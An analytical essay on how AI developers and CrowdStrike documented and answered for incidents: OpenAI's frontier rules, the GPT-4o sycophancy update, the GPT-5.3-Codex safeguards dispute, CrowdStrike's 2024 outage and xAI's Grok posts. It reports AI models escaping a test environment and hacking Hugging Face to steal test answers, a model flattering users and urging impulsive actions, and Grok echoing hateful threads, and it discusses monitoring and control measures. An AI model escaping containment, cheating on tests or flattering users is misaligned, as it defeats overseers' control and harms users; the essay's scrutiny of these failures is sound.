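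A "frontier" model is roughly one of the most capable in existence, but developers can draw that line in different places. On 15 April, the day after the launch, OpenAI issued a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out its rules for handling severe risks. The rules cover every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally. They give two older models, o1 and o3, as examples but do not define the term. In doubtful cases an internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, decides whether the rules apply. OpenAI also promised to publish its findings with each frontier model release. The company therefore decides which models count as frontier, and thus whether the public gets a report.

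A reasonable argument supports OpenAI's position. The framework deals with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that is no more capable than others OpenAI has already tested probably adds little to those dangers, so repeating every test would be a poor use of time.

But cards also cover ordinary failures, which can occur in any model, not only the most capable. When OpenAI later brought GPT-4.1 into ChatGPT, VentureBeat reported the model's safety scores. GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), behind both o3 and the small, cheap GPT-4o-mini. On jailbreak prompts collected from people, it scored 0.96. A company choosing a model for its customer service in April would have wanted both figures.

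### The April update to GPT-4o

In the third case, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o inside ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 without giving it a new model name or release label. The update made the model excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and acknowledged that this behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

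About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began withdrawing the GPT‑4o update on 28 April. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that free users had the earlier version back and that paying users would get it later that day (The Decoder, 2025). OpenAI first said that it had given too much weight in training to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings.

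The company documented the update only after withdrawing it. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, had found the first explanation "relatively thin", but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. It included a detailed account of how OpenAI makes and tests updates, and revealed that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had received five major ones since its launch. Any card from the launch described a model that had changed a good deal since. Someone examining a conversation from that weekend needs its date, because "GPT-4o" alone does not identify the model that wrote the replies. (This could matter in lawsuits over GPT-4o conversations.)

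OpenAI's framework included a version boundary for incremental updates that brought "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Making a model more flattering does not make it more capable, so OpenAI could change how GPT-4o responded to millions of users without crossing that boundary.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI published a detailed system card for GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, and the card became part of the evidence against the company. Within days the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required. California's SB 53, in force since January, had made such promises enforceable against large developers, so a breach could cost OpenAI millions of dollars. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the allegation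 and OpenAI's reply that it was confident it had complied.

The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, meaning that it might automate serious cyberattacks. For models at that level, a table in the framework lists risks in one column and safeguards in the next. In the disputed item, which is in the safeguards column, OpenAI commits to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" whenever it deploys such a model internally on a large scale. The item contains no other condition. Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving the developer or sabotaging research.

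OpenAI relies on wording in the framework's risk column, where it warns that a model able to get around controls such as monitoring could, in "conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", undermine its handling of every other risk. OpenAI says it meant the long-range autonomy condition to apply to the safeguards as well. It therefore considers that they were not required for GPT-5.3-Codex, which in its view could not work independently over long periods. OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and would clarify it in future.

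The table's structure gives OpenAI some support, since safeguards exist to deal with risks and it is natural to read the two columns together. But another table in the same framework has an entry for long-range autonomy, which requires a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model with that capability is rated High in any tracked category. If the cybersecurity item applied only to autonomous models, it would largely repeat that requirement. The Midas Project's reading therefore seems better, though OpenAI may be sincere about what it intended. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

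Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company still has to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Under the framework, a model has this capability only if it can carry out something like a whole cyberattack without human direction, deceiving people if necessary. OpenAI admitted in the card that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes. A spokesperson said that the substitute tests had not shown the capability, and that internal experts' judgment confirmed the result.

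Other results in the card were mixed. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that Irregular, an outside security laboratory, gave it. However, OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in the company's own simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new results after tens of hours of analysis.

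OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High for cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. It was less cautious about autonomy, where it took a lack of evidence as enough to treat the model as not High. If it had been equally cautious about both, the safeguards would have been required even on its own reading of the requirement. OpenAI also did not claim to have met the requirement in another way. It had monitored internal use for five months, but conceded that this monitoring took place after the fact and would not adequately safeguard against internal risks.

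California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation in February, and no regulator or court appears to have ruled on the complaint since. The argument resumed in July 2026, after two of OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a stronger model that it had kept internal. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026). Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. His question is fair for the July models, but their behavior is weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was older and less capable.

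California opened a formal investigation into the later Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November it sued OpenAI. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) also reports allegations of deceptive safety claims. The department said the suit was over cybersecurity incidents, and it has not publicly decided what the disputed table means.

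### OpenAI's current rules

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit the new laws, while calling the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The new document is the company's official safety framework under California law. It does not contain the disputed item about misalignment safeguards, so a similar complaint today would probably have to rely on different wording.

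OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally, including previews and models with any other release label. OpenAI documents their risk assessments in a report. Whether a model is covered depends on legal definitions of a frontier model, so OpenAI has less room to call a model non-frontier than it had with GPT-4.1. In 2025, by contrast, Google tied its fuller report on Gemini 2.5 to general availability.

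Updates are less likely to get a new report. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will revise a report if its reasons for considering the model's severe risks acceptable have been materially undermined, for example by further training that materially changes what the model can do. These risks include incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to revise the reports on its most capable models, and may decline if, for instance, it plans to release a more capable model within a month. An update like GPT-4o's in April 2025 would probably still not require a new report.

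The framework covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets round oversight. The Hugging Face incident exposed a gap here. OpenAI admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that its monitoring had not covered every training run or internal use in which models had tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity.

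The requirements are stricter for Astra, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* identified in September as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI monitors all use of Astra with tools. By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* had set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

OpenAI has also asked California to require monitoring of models while companies are still training and testing them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes an executive at another AI company who thinks this could burden smaller competitors but accepts that such protections may be needed anyway. A legal duty would at least bring dangerous events before release under scrutiny, even when the model has no public name.

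### Does staged release need a label?

Developers usually defend early releases by saying that real use uncovers faults that tests miss, and OpenAI has good evidence for this. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a small number of staff used a model designed for long tasks and found new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. This worked because few people had access to the model, and OpenAI was monitoring its use and could withdraw it. It would have worked equally well without the label "experimental".

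A developer can also limit what a system can reach. When OpenAI first launched its Codex agent in the cloud, the agent had no internet access and users could not enable it, so this protection did not depend on users heeding warnings. The restriction reduced risks such as malicious instructions on web pages while OpenAI collected feedback. Users wanted access, and OpenAI later let them choose which sites the agent could visit.

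The fault in the GPT-4o update also became clear quickly, but only after OpenAI had released the update to a very large audience. Releasing it to a small group first might have brought the same complaints while affecting far fewer people. Calling the update "experimental" would not have reduced the number of people affected if OpenAI still sent it to everyone.

A label can still do some good if it persuades people to check a model's answers, keep it away from important work and report what goes wrong. The AAA Foundation's experiment with "AutonoDrive" suggests that how a company presents a system affects how carefully people use it. But the label has to be consistent with the rest of the presentation, and Google was advertising its experimental model as its most intelligent. People would also be better at finding faults if they knew what the developer had already tested, which is a reason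 to publish at least a short model card on the day of release.

Limiting access to a model does not always protect outsiders. One of the models in the Hugging Face incident had not been released at all, yet it still reached another company's systems. Keeping a model internal protects outsiders only if the test environment contains it and someone is monitoring it. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

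## CrowdStrike's content update of July 2024

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, ChatGPT users could not decline the new behaviour. Businesses that bought CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, had more say, because they could keep their machines one or two versions behind the newest release. But this setting did not cover a second kind of update CrowdStrike sent out. On 19 July 2024, one of those updates crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*.

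CrowdStrike publicly accepted that its software was at fault. It has not accepted responsibility for how long the disruption lasted at Delta Air Lines, and the two companies are still in court.

### Sensor releases and rapid response content

Falcon relies on a sensor, a program on each protected computer that watches for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor is a driver that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The driver loads early in startup so that it can catch malware that also loads early.

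CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains the two ways the company changed what a sensor did. The first, Sensor Content, includes program code and AI models and came only with a numbered release of the sensor. CrowdStrike tested each release, ran it on its own machines, gave it to early adopters and then offered it to everyone. Customers could choose the latest version (N), the one before it (N-1) or the one before that (N-2) for each part of their fleet.

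Rapid Response Content consisted of rules for recognising suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike sent these rules from the cloud in "channel files", which the sensor's existing code read and applied. Unlike sensor releases, the files were not rolled out in stages, and the version settings did not affect them. CrowdStrike stressed that this content was configuration data and "not code or a kernel driver".

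A fast channel is useful because attacks can begin before a security company finishes testing a new driver, and because customers who are cautious about new software may still want protection against the latest attacks.

### How Channel File 291 crashed Windows

The fault began with sensor version 7.11, which CrowdStrike released in February 2024. It added a template for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes and other mechanisms Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's engineers could later write detection rules by filling in the template's fields. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) found that the file defining the template listed 21 input fields while the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

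This did no harm for nearly five months. The first rules, which CrowdStrike sent out in March and April, had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches any value, so the sensor did not need to read the missing one.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules in Channel File 291, one of which specified what the 21st value had to match. The next time Windows notified the sensor of relevant activity, the sensor tried to fetch the 21st entry from a list of 20. This out-of-bounds read returned whatever lay in memory just past the end of the list, which the sensor treated as an address and tried to read from. The code checked that the address was not empty, but the address was invalid. Such an error usually closes only the program in which it occurs, but because this code ran in the kernel, it crashed Windows.

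Restarting a computer could repeat the crash, because the sensor's driver loads early and would read the same faulty channel file from the disk. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty content at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. That protected machines that had not yet received it, but many of the others needed repair by hand. About 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July.

### Why the checks missed it

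CrowdStrike had several checks, but nearly all of them either used a wildcard in the 21st field or assumed that the 21st value existed.

| Check | Why it missed the fault | What CrowdStrike changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building the sensor | The build tools did not compare the number of fields defined with the number of values supplied | The tools now make this comparison |
| Automated tests during development | All 12 test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field | Tests now put a specific criterion in every field |
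| Stress test on 5 March | The test rule accepted any value | CrowdStrike now tests every new rule, not only the first one for each template |
| Content Validator, which checks rules before release | It checked the new rules against the definition, which listed 21 fields | It was to reject rules that use more fields than the sensor supplies |
| Content Interpreter, which applies rules on the customer's machine | It did not check whether the value it was fetching existed | It now checks before reading |

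The four earlier rules had also run on customers' machines without trouble. CrowdStrike gave this as one of its reasons for releasing the July rules, along with the March stress test and its trust in the validator. But none of the earlier rules had used the 21st value, so their success was no evidence that a rule using it would work.

Outside certification had a similar gap. CrowdStrike submits each new Windows sensor release to Microsoft's hardware certification programme, which tests it with the channel files current at the time. A sensor certified in the spring could therefore receive rules in July that did not exist when it was tested.

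### The limits of staying on an older version

The faulty update affected Windows machines running sensor version 7.11 or later that were online during those 78 minutes and received it. Choosing N-2 protected a customer's machines only if it kept them on a sensor older than 7.11. Otherwise, administrators who had delayed upgrades so that others would find the bugs first got the new rules on the same morning as everyone else, and the sensor's version number did not change.

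In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike wrote that the event "was not triggered by Sensor Content" and that customers had "complete control" over sensor deployment. Both statements are accurate, but together they suggest that the fault lay in the rules and that the numbered software was sound. CrowdStrike's fuller analysis contradicted this thirteen days later. The missing value and the missing check were both flaws in sensor code that CrowdStrike had released in February, after the more thorough kind of testing.

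Two documents that the company issued on the same day in August differ in a similar way. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) states that the sensor expected 20 fields while the update provided 21, which makes the update's number sound wrong. In the full analysis, CrowdStrike calls 21 the correct number and describes changing the sensor to supply it. CrowdStrike had to fix the software in every Windows sensor version back to 7.11 and improve the checks on the rules.

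The distinction between code and content still helped engineers understand how the change had reached so many machines so quickly and which release process lacked safeguards. But it is a poor guide to risk, because data that controls a kernel driver's behavior can crash a computer just as new code can. CrowdStrike deserves credit for publishing enough detail for outsiders to see this, including a commented analysis of a crashed machine's memory.

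AI products have the same two channels. A business may insist on a fixed version of a model, but the company running the service can still change the system prompt, filters or settings around it. For example, a change to the instructions that xAI's chatbot Grok received altered its replies. After such a change, the model's version number would still be correct but would not reflect the change. The change can also be harder to notice than CrowdStrike's, because a chatbot can start giving worse answers without crashing.

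### Staged rollout and customer control

CrowdStrike now releases rapid response rules in stages, first to a small "canary" group and then to successively wider rings of machines. At each stage the company waits and collects data, and it can withdraw the rule if something goes wrong. This is probably the most valuable of the changes, because it can catch faults that no one thought to test for. Channel File 291 crashed machines so quickly that even a small first group would very likely have exposed the problem.

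Customers can also choose where and when they receive rapid response content, and can subscribe to its release notes. CrowdStrike hired two outside security firms to review the sensor's code and commissioned an independent review of its quality process from development to deployment.

Customers who have more control over updates also take on some responsibility. A hospital that delays new rules by a day is safer from another faulty update but goes without the latest detections for that day. If an attacker gets in during the delay, CrowdStrike can point out that the hospital chose to wait.

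### Who caused Delta's five-day disruption?

CrowdStrike apologized "unreservedly" in its *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). Delta, whose operations suffered the most of any American airline's, also wanted compensation. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, according to ABC News' *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech outage that canceled flights*. Australian Aviation's *Delta Air Lines to face class action over CrowdStrike outage* (2025) reports that Delta put the cost at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel. CrowdStrike lawyer Michael Carlinsky replied in August 2024 that the company's liability should be under $10 million, according to Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024).

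CrowdStrike and Microsoft both blamed Delta's slow recovery on its ageing IT systems and its refusal of their help. Passengers suing Delta similarly allege that CrowdStrike offered assistance within hours and that its chief executive, George Kurtz, contacted Delta's chief executive personally, but that Delta declined or did not respond.

CrowdStrike's best evidence is that other airlines recovered faster. American and United were running almost normally within three days, while Delta took five, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. This suggests that something particular to Delta prolonged the disruption, though not necessarily neglect. An airline that had installed Falcon on more of its essential systems would also have had more to repair, and Delta says it had to reset 40,000 servers manually. Even if Delta was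 wholly to blame for the two extra days, that would not explain the first three days of disruption.

In its complaint, Delta accuses CrowdStrike of cutting corners, bypassing "the very testing and certification processes it advertised", and deploying the update without minimal testing or a staged rollout. CrowdStrike confirmed in its analysis that it did not stage the rollout. Delta overstates the lack of testing, since CrowdStrike had stress-tested the template and run the July rules through its validator. But CrowdStrike had not tried the new rules in the part of the sensor that would apply them, and doing so with an input in place might well have revealed the crash.

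The US Department of Transportation classified the cancellations as "controllable" by the airline, according to AutismIT Wiki's *Delta Air Lines v. Crowdstrike*. The classification mattered to passengers seeking hotel rooms and meals, because airlines generally owe them more after a controllable disruption. It is weak evidence about who caused the outage, because the department was dealing with Delta's obligations to its passengers, not CrowdStrike's obligations to Delta. iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reported that the department has since closed its investigation of the airline.

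### The lawsuit and the contract

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let part of the case continue. Transportation Today described the ruling as dismantling most of the lawsuit, whereas Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could pursue much of it. The judge rejected or cut back Delta's fraud allegations, and Delta had already withdrawn its product liability claim. The claims of gross negligence and computer trespass survived. In discussing negligence, she noted that CrowdStrike's president had publicly said the company did something "horribly wrong". At this stage she had to assume that Delta's allegations were true, and Georgia sets a low bar for letting a case proceed.

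The trespass claim may depend on the difference between the two kinds of update. According to Transportation Today, Delta alleges that it had opted out of automatic updates and that CrowdStrike therefore entered its computers without permission. If Delta's choice applied only to new sensor versions, CrowdStrike may have complied with it. If the two companies understood "automatic updates" to mean any change that arrived by itself, Delta has the better argument. The court has not yet decided.

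A victory on either claim might still bring Delta little money. The companies' 2022 contract caps liability and excludes indirect losses, which would presumably include much of the revenue from cancelled flights. Georgia's economic loss rule also generally bars a company from suing for a wrong such as negligence to recover losses covered by a contract. Judge Ellerbe was unpersuaded by Delta's general arguments against applying the rule, and observed that two sophisticated businesses could have written their contract to avoid it. Carlinsky, CrowdStrike's lawyer, expects the cap to limit any award to single-digit millions of dollars, but no court has set a figure.

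In its report for the quarter ending in April 2026, CrowdStrike wrote that discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial, was continuing. No trial, settlement or ruling on liability appears to have followed. A federal court dismissed a separate lawsuit by investors in January 2026, and that judgment is final, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*. By the end of April 2026, CrowdStrike had recorded about $196 million in expenses related to the outage, after insurance.

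Airline passengers also sued CrowdStrike, for negligence and public nuisance. A federal court dismissed their case in June 2025, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026. Passengers have had somewhat more success against Delta. Caulder (2026), in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*, reported in January that a federal judge had allowed them to revive some of their claims.

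## xAI's explanations for Grok's offensive posts

The chatbot Grok posted offensive replies on the social network X in two incidents in 2025. Both times its developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, attributed the posts to the instructions around the model. xAI had built both the model and the scaffold around it, and was also X's parent company, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*. Blaming the scaffold instead of the model therefore still left xAI responsible, though it could protect the reputation of a model that xAI also offered to businesses.

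### How posts reach the model

X users summon Grok by typing "@grok" in a post. The scaffold then gives the model a text containing the system prompt, any further instructions that the scaffold's code adds, the user's post, usually some of the thread above it, and sometimes search results. The model reads all of this as one sequence and writes its reply by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

Markers in the input separate the system prompt from the rest, and training teaches a model to give the system prompt more weight. But a stranger's post is also part of the input and can still affect the reply. A system prompt instruction, such as one to match the tone of the thread, can strengthen that influence. The same model may behave differently in Grok's private chat window, where the scaffold supplies other instructions and there is no public thread.

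### The "white genocide" replies

On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers, in reply to unrelated questions. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then discussed attacks on farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

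xAI explained itself late the next day. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, it said, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide* quotes the statement, in which xAI also promised to publish its system prompts and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. xAI added that the change had circumvented its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

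The replies fit this account well. One topic appeared in unrelated conversations and vanished the same day, which is easy to cause by editing a prompt but very hard by retraining a model. The model contributed by following a bad instruction too literally.

Outsiders cannot check whether the change was unauthorized, because xAI did not say who made it. xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when users found that Grok had been set to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). Even if both employees broke the rules, xAI was responsible for a system in which one person could change Grok's public responses.

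### Sixteen hours in July

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That weekend xAI changed the published system prompt to tell Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Fortune (2025) reported on the morning of 8 July that users were complaining that the bot had moved to the right.

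By then a second change was live. xAI later said it had updated "a code path upstream of the @grok bot" at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and that the update had added some old instructions by mistake. The next day Grok made antisemitic remarks about a Jewish surname, named Hitler as the person best suited to deal with "anti-white hate", and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed the replies that morning but did not disable the bot until about 3:13 p.m., at least three hours later, even though it had promised a monitoring team in May.

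Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) describes the statement that xAI issued late on 11 July. xAI apologized "deeply" and identified three lines in Grok's instructions as the main causes. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was to understand the tone of a post and reflect it in the response, and the third was to "reply to the post just like a human" and keep it engaging. xAI found these lines through ablations, which means removing parts of a system one at a time to see what changes. The lines had led Grok to ignore its "core values" and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

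This fairly specific explanation corrected the early press coverage, which had blamed the "politically incorrect" line in the published prompt because that was the change reporters could see. xAI removed that line on 8 July but restored a prompt allowing politically incorrect answers a week later, so the company evidently did not regard the permission as the main cause. The old instructions had apparently entered through the code, where readers of the published prompt would not have found them.

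In the full text of the statement, copied in *Groks instructies*, xAI describes how it evaluates each new model and then tests it again once it is connected to the bot, but does not say whether the update of 7 July went through the same tests. Either the tests missed the problem or xAI could change the bot without running them, much as CrowdStrike could with its content updates.

### Was the fault independent of the model?

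xAI called the update "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok". As a description of what xAI's staff changed that night, this may be entirely accurate. They changed code that supplied instructions and left the model alone. Many readers took it as a statement about the cause of the posts. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior*, for example, reported that xAI was blaming a faulty system prompt rather than the model.

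That broader claim does not follow. In May the instruction supplied the topic, but none of the lines xAI published in July mentions Jews or Hitler. They told the model to match the tone of the thread and not to worry about giving offence. The hateful content came partly from the threads, where neo-Nazi accounts were goading the bot, and partly from what the model had learned in training. For the posts to appear, the model also had to put the tone instruction ahead of any training it had against praising Hitler.

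xAI's best evidence for blaming the scaffold is that no other service using a Grok model was affected. The blogger thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, likewise noted that by all reports the private version of Grok had behaved normally. This is good evidence that something about the public bot set off the behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model was sound, because the private version did not have the old instructions or crowds of people trying to provoke it in public.

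xAI also called the instructions "deprecated", which implies that the bot had used them before. If an earlier model had followed the same lines for months without praising Hitler, that would suggest that a change in the model had made them dangerous. xAI did not say when it had used them or what had happened then.

There is also some doubt about which model was running. Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, suspected that xAI had put its next model, Grok 4, on X before announcing it on 9 July. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* gives the evidence, mainly that the bot had answered a question in the first person as if it were Musk, and that Grok 4 was later found to consult Musk's opinions. This evidence is only suggestive, but xAI's statement does not name the model version. If Walls is right, the model and its instructions changed at nearly the same time.

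### An experiment to separate model and scaffold

Investigators could settle much of this by replaying the threads of 8 July, with the same posts and search results, through each combination of two models and two sets of instructions. They would need to run each combination many times, because a model's replies vary, and graders should not know which combination produced each reply. The number of antisemitic replies per hundred might look like this (the figures are invented).

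| | Instructions before the update | Instructions after the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok's model | 0 | 30 |
| Another company's model | 0 | 2 |

With these results, the update triggered the behaviour, but mainly because of how Grok's model responded to it. Dividing the blame into percentages would make little sense, since replacing either the instructions or the model would prevent nearly all the antisemitic replies. If the other model had also produced about 30 antisemitic replies, the instructions would be dangerous for models in general, and xAI's "independent" would be close to right in the broader sense too. If Grok's model had already produced 25 such replies before the update, the main problem would be the model or the rest of its scaffold.

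xAI says it did roughly what the first row requires. It removed lines to find the harmful ones, and after deleting the old instructions it simulated the threads again to confirm that the problem had gone. It published no counts, though, and it did not report trying the instructions on anyone else's model.

The New York Times later ran a similar test, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, the interface that lets outside programs use a model, and added the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. With the May prompt, Grok declined to answer whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more incidents. A version for businesses without xAI's editorial instructions gave much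 more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

So xAI's prompts clearly could change what Grok said, but they did not give xAI full control. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that by 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right, while about a third had moved to the left. The test did not cover hateful threads, and the reporters did not try xAI's prompts on other companies' models.

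Thezvi was "very confident" that the published "politically incorrect" line would not have caused anything like Grok's posts in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and suspected that xAI had also retrained the model. This judgment was untested and came before xAI disclosed the old instructions, which were considerably more reckless than that line.

Later research supports the idea that a scaffold's effect depends on the model inside it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports a test of three models in four scaffolds. One scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.7 to the top score on a measure of how it interacts with users but had no detectable effect on GPT-4o.

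*Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) shows how investigators might try to divide a difference in behaviour among its causes. Two set-ups of Anthropic's Claude differed by 25 percentage points in how they handled posts on a forum about building computers. Changing only the model version accounted for about 2.5 points, the default system prompt for about 10, and the rest of the scaffold for about 12.5. With 40 trials for each combination, the margin of error was about 15 points either way, so the exact shares are unreliable, but the model version also had the smallest effect in two repeat runs. People using the product could not see any of the three separately.

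### Musk's remark about the foundation model

Musk gave other explanations in the same week. On 9 July he said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. He also blamed "a system prompt regression that allowed people to manipulate Grok", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler*. On 12 July, the date on xAI's own statement, he complained in a post reproduced by Maginative that it was hard to avoid both an overly "woke" Grok and "mechahitler". He wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

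Most of these statements are compatible. A mistaken update could have added an instruction to copy the tone of a thread, users could have exploited it, and bad training data could have made the result much worse. Musk's "system prompt regression" is probably a loose name for the code update. His remark about the foundation model conflicts with xAI's statement only if "independent" means that the model contributed nothing. He was also describing a general difficulty in steering Grok's politics rather than reporting what went wrong on the night of 7 July.

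Blaming users is less convincing. Some did try to make Grok say terrible things, but Engadget reported that it sometimes made Nazi references unprompted. xAI had also instructed Grok to match users' tone.

The fixes to Grok 4 in mid-July concerned a different problem. When people asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, Grok 4 often searched for Musk's posts first, although its system prompt contained no instruction to do so. On 13 July, xAI accepted that this was a fault in the model, writing in the prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Two days later, xAI instructed the model to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

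xAI used a prompt to suppress behaviour that it attributed to Grok 4 itself, so fixing a problem by changing the prompt does not prove that the prompt caused it. In the earlier incident, removing the old instructions stopped the antisemitic posts, but the model may still have been at fault.

The earlier posts also affected the new model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI explained that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI responded by telling the model not to trust outside sources about its identity. The deployed prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) also instructs Grok 4 to reject any vulgar earlier Grok posts in its search results.

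Grok has since done well on a simpler test. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), it condemned Nazism in the strongest terms every time, even to a user who thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly. The test did not recreate the July 2025 threads, and it cannot show whether xAI improved the model, the scaffold or both.

### Sexualised images and X's users

In late December 2025, people began using Grok on X to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. X's safety account replied on 3 January that anyone "using or prompting Grok to make illegal content" would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) noted that the statement contained no apology for what Grok could do. New terms of service that took effect on 15 January made users responsible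 for the AI content they create, according to Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026).

People who ask for such images bear responsibility for them, and punishing them is reasonable. But Grok made the images and its account posted them, and X could limit what Grok would make. By 15 January, X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, welcomed this and kept its investigation open.

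Under British law, a platform cannot meet its own duties by blaming its users. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists what the provider itself must do, including assessing the risk of illegal content and taking proportionate steps to prevent people from encountering it. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to these duties, and has not yet made a finding.

The European Commission's investigation is also unfinished. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had filed three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. If the Commission agrees, X will not be able to leave Grok out of these reports by treating it as a separate product.

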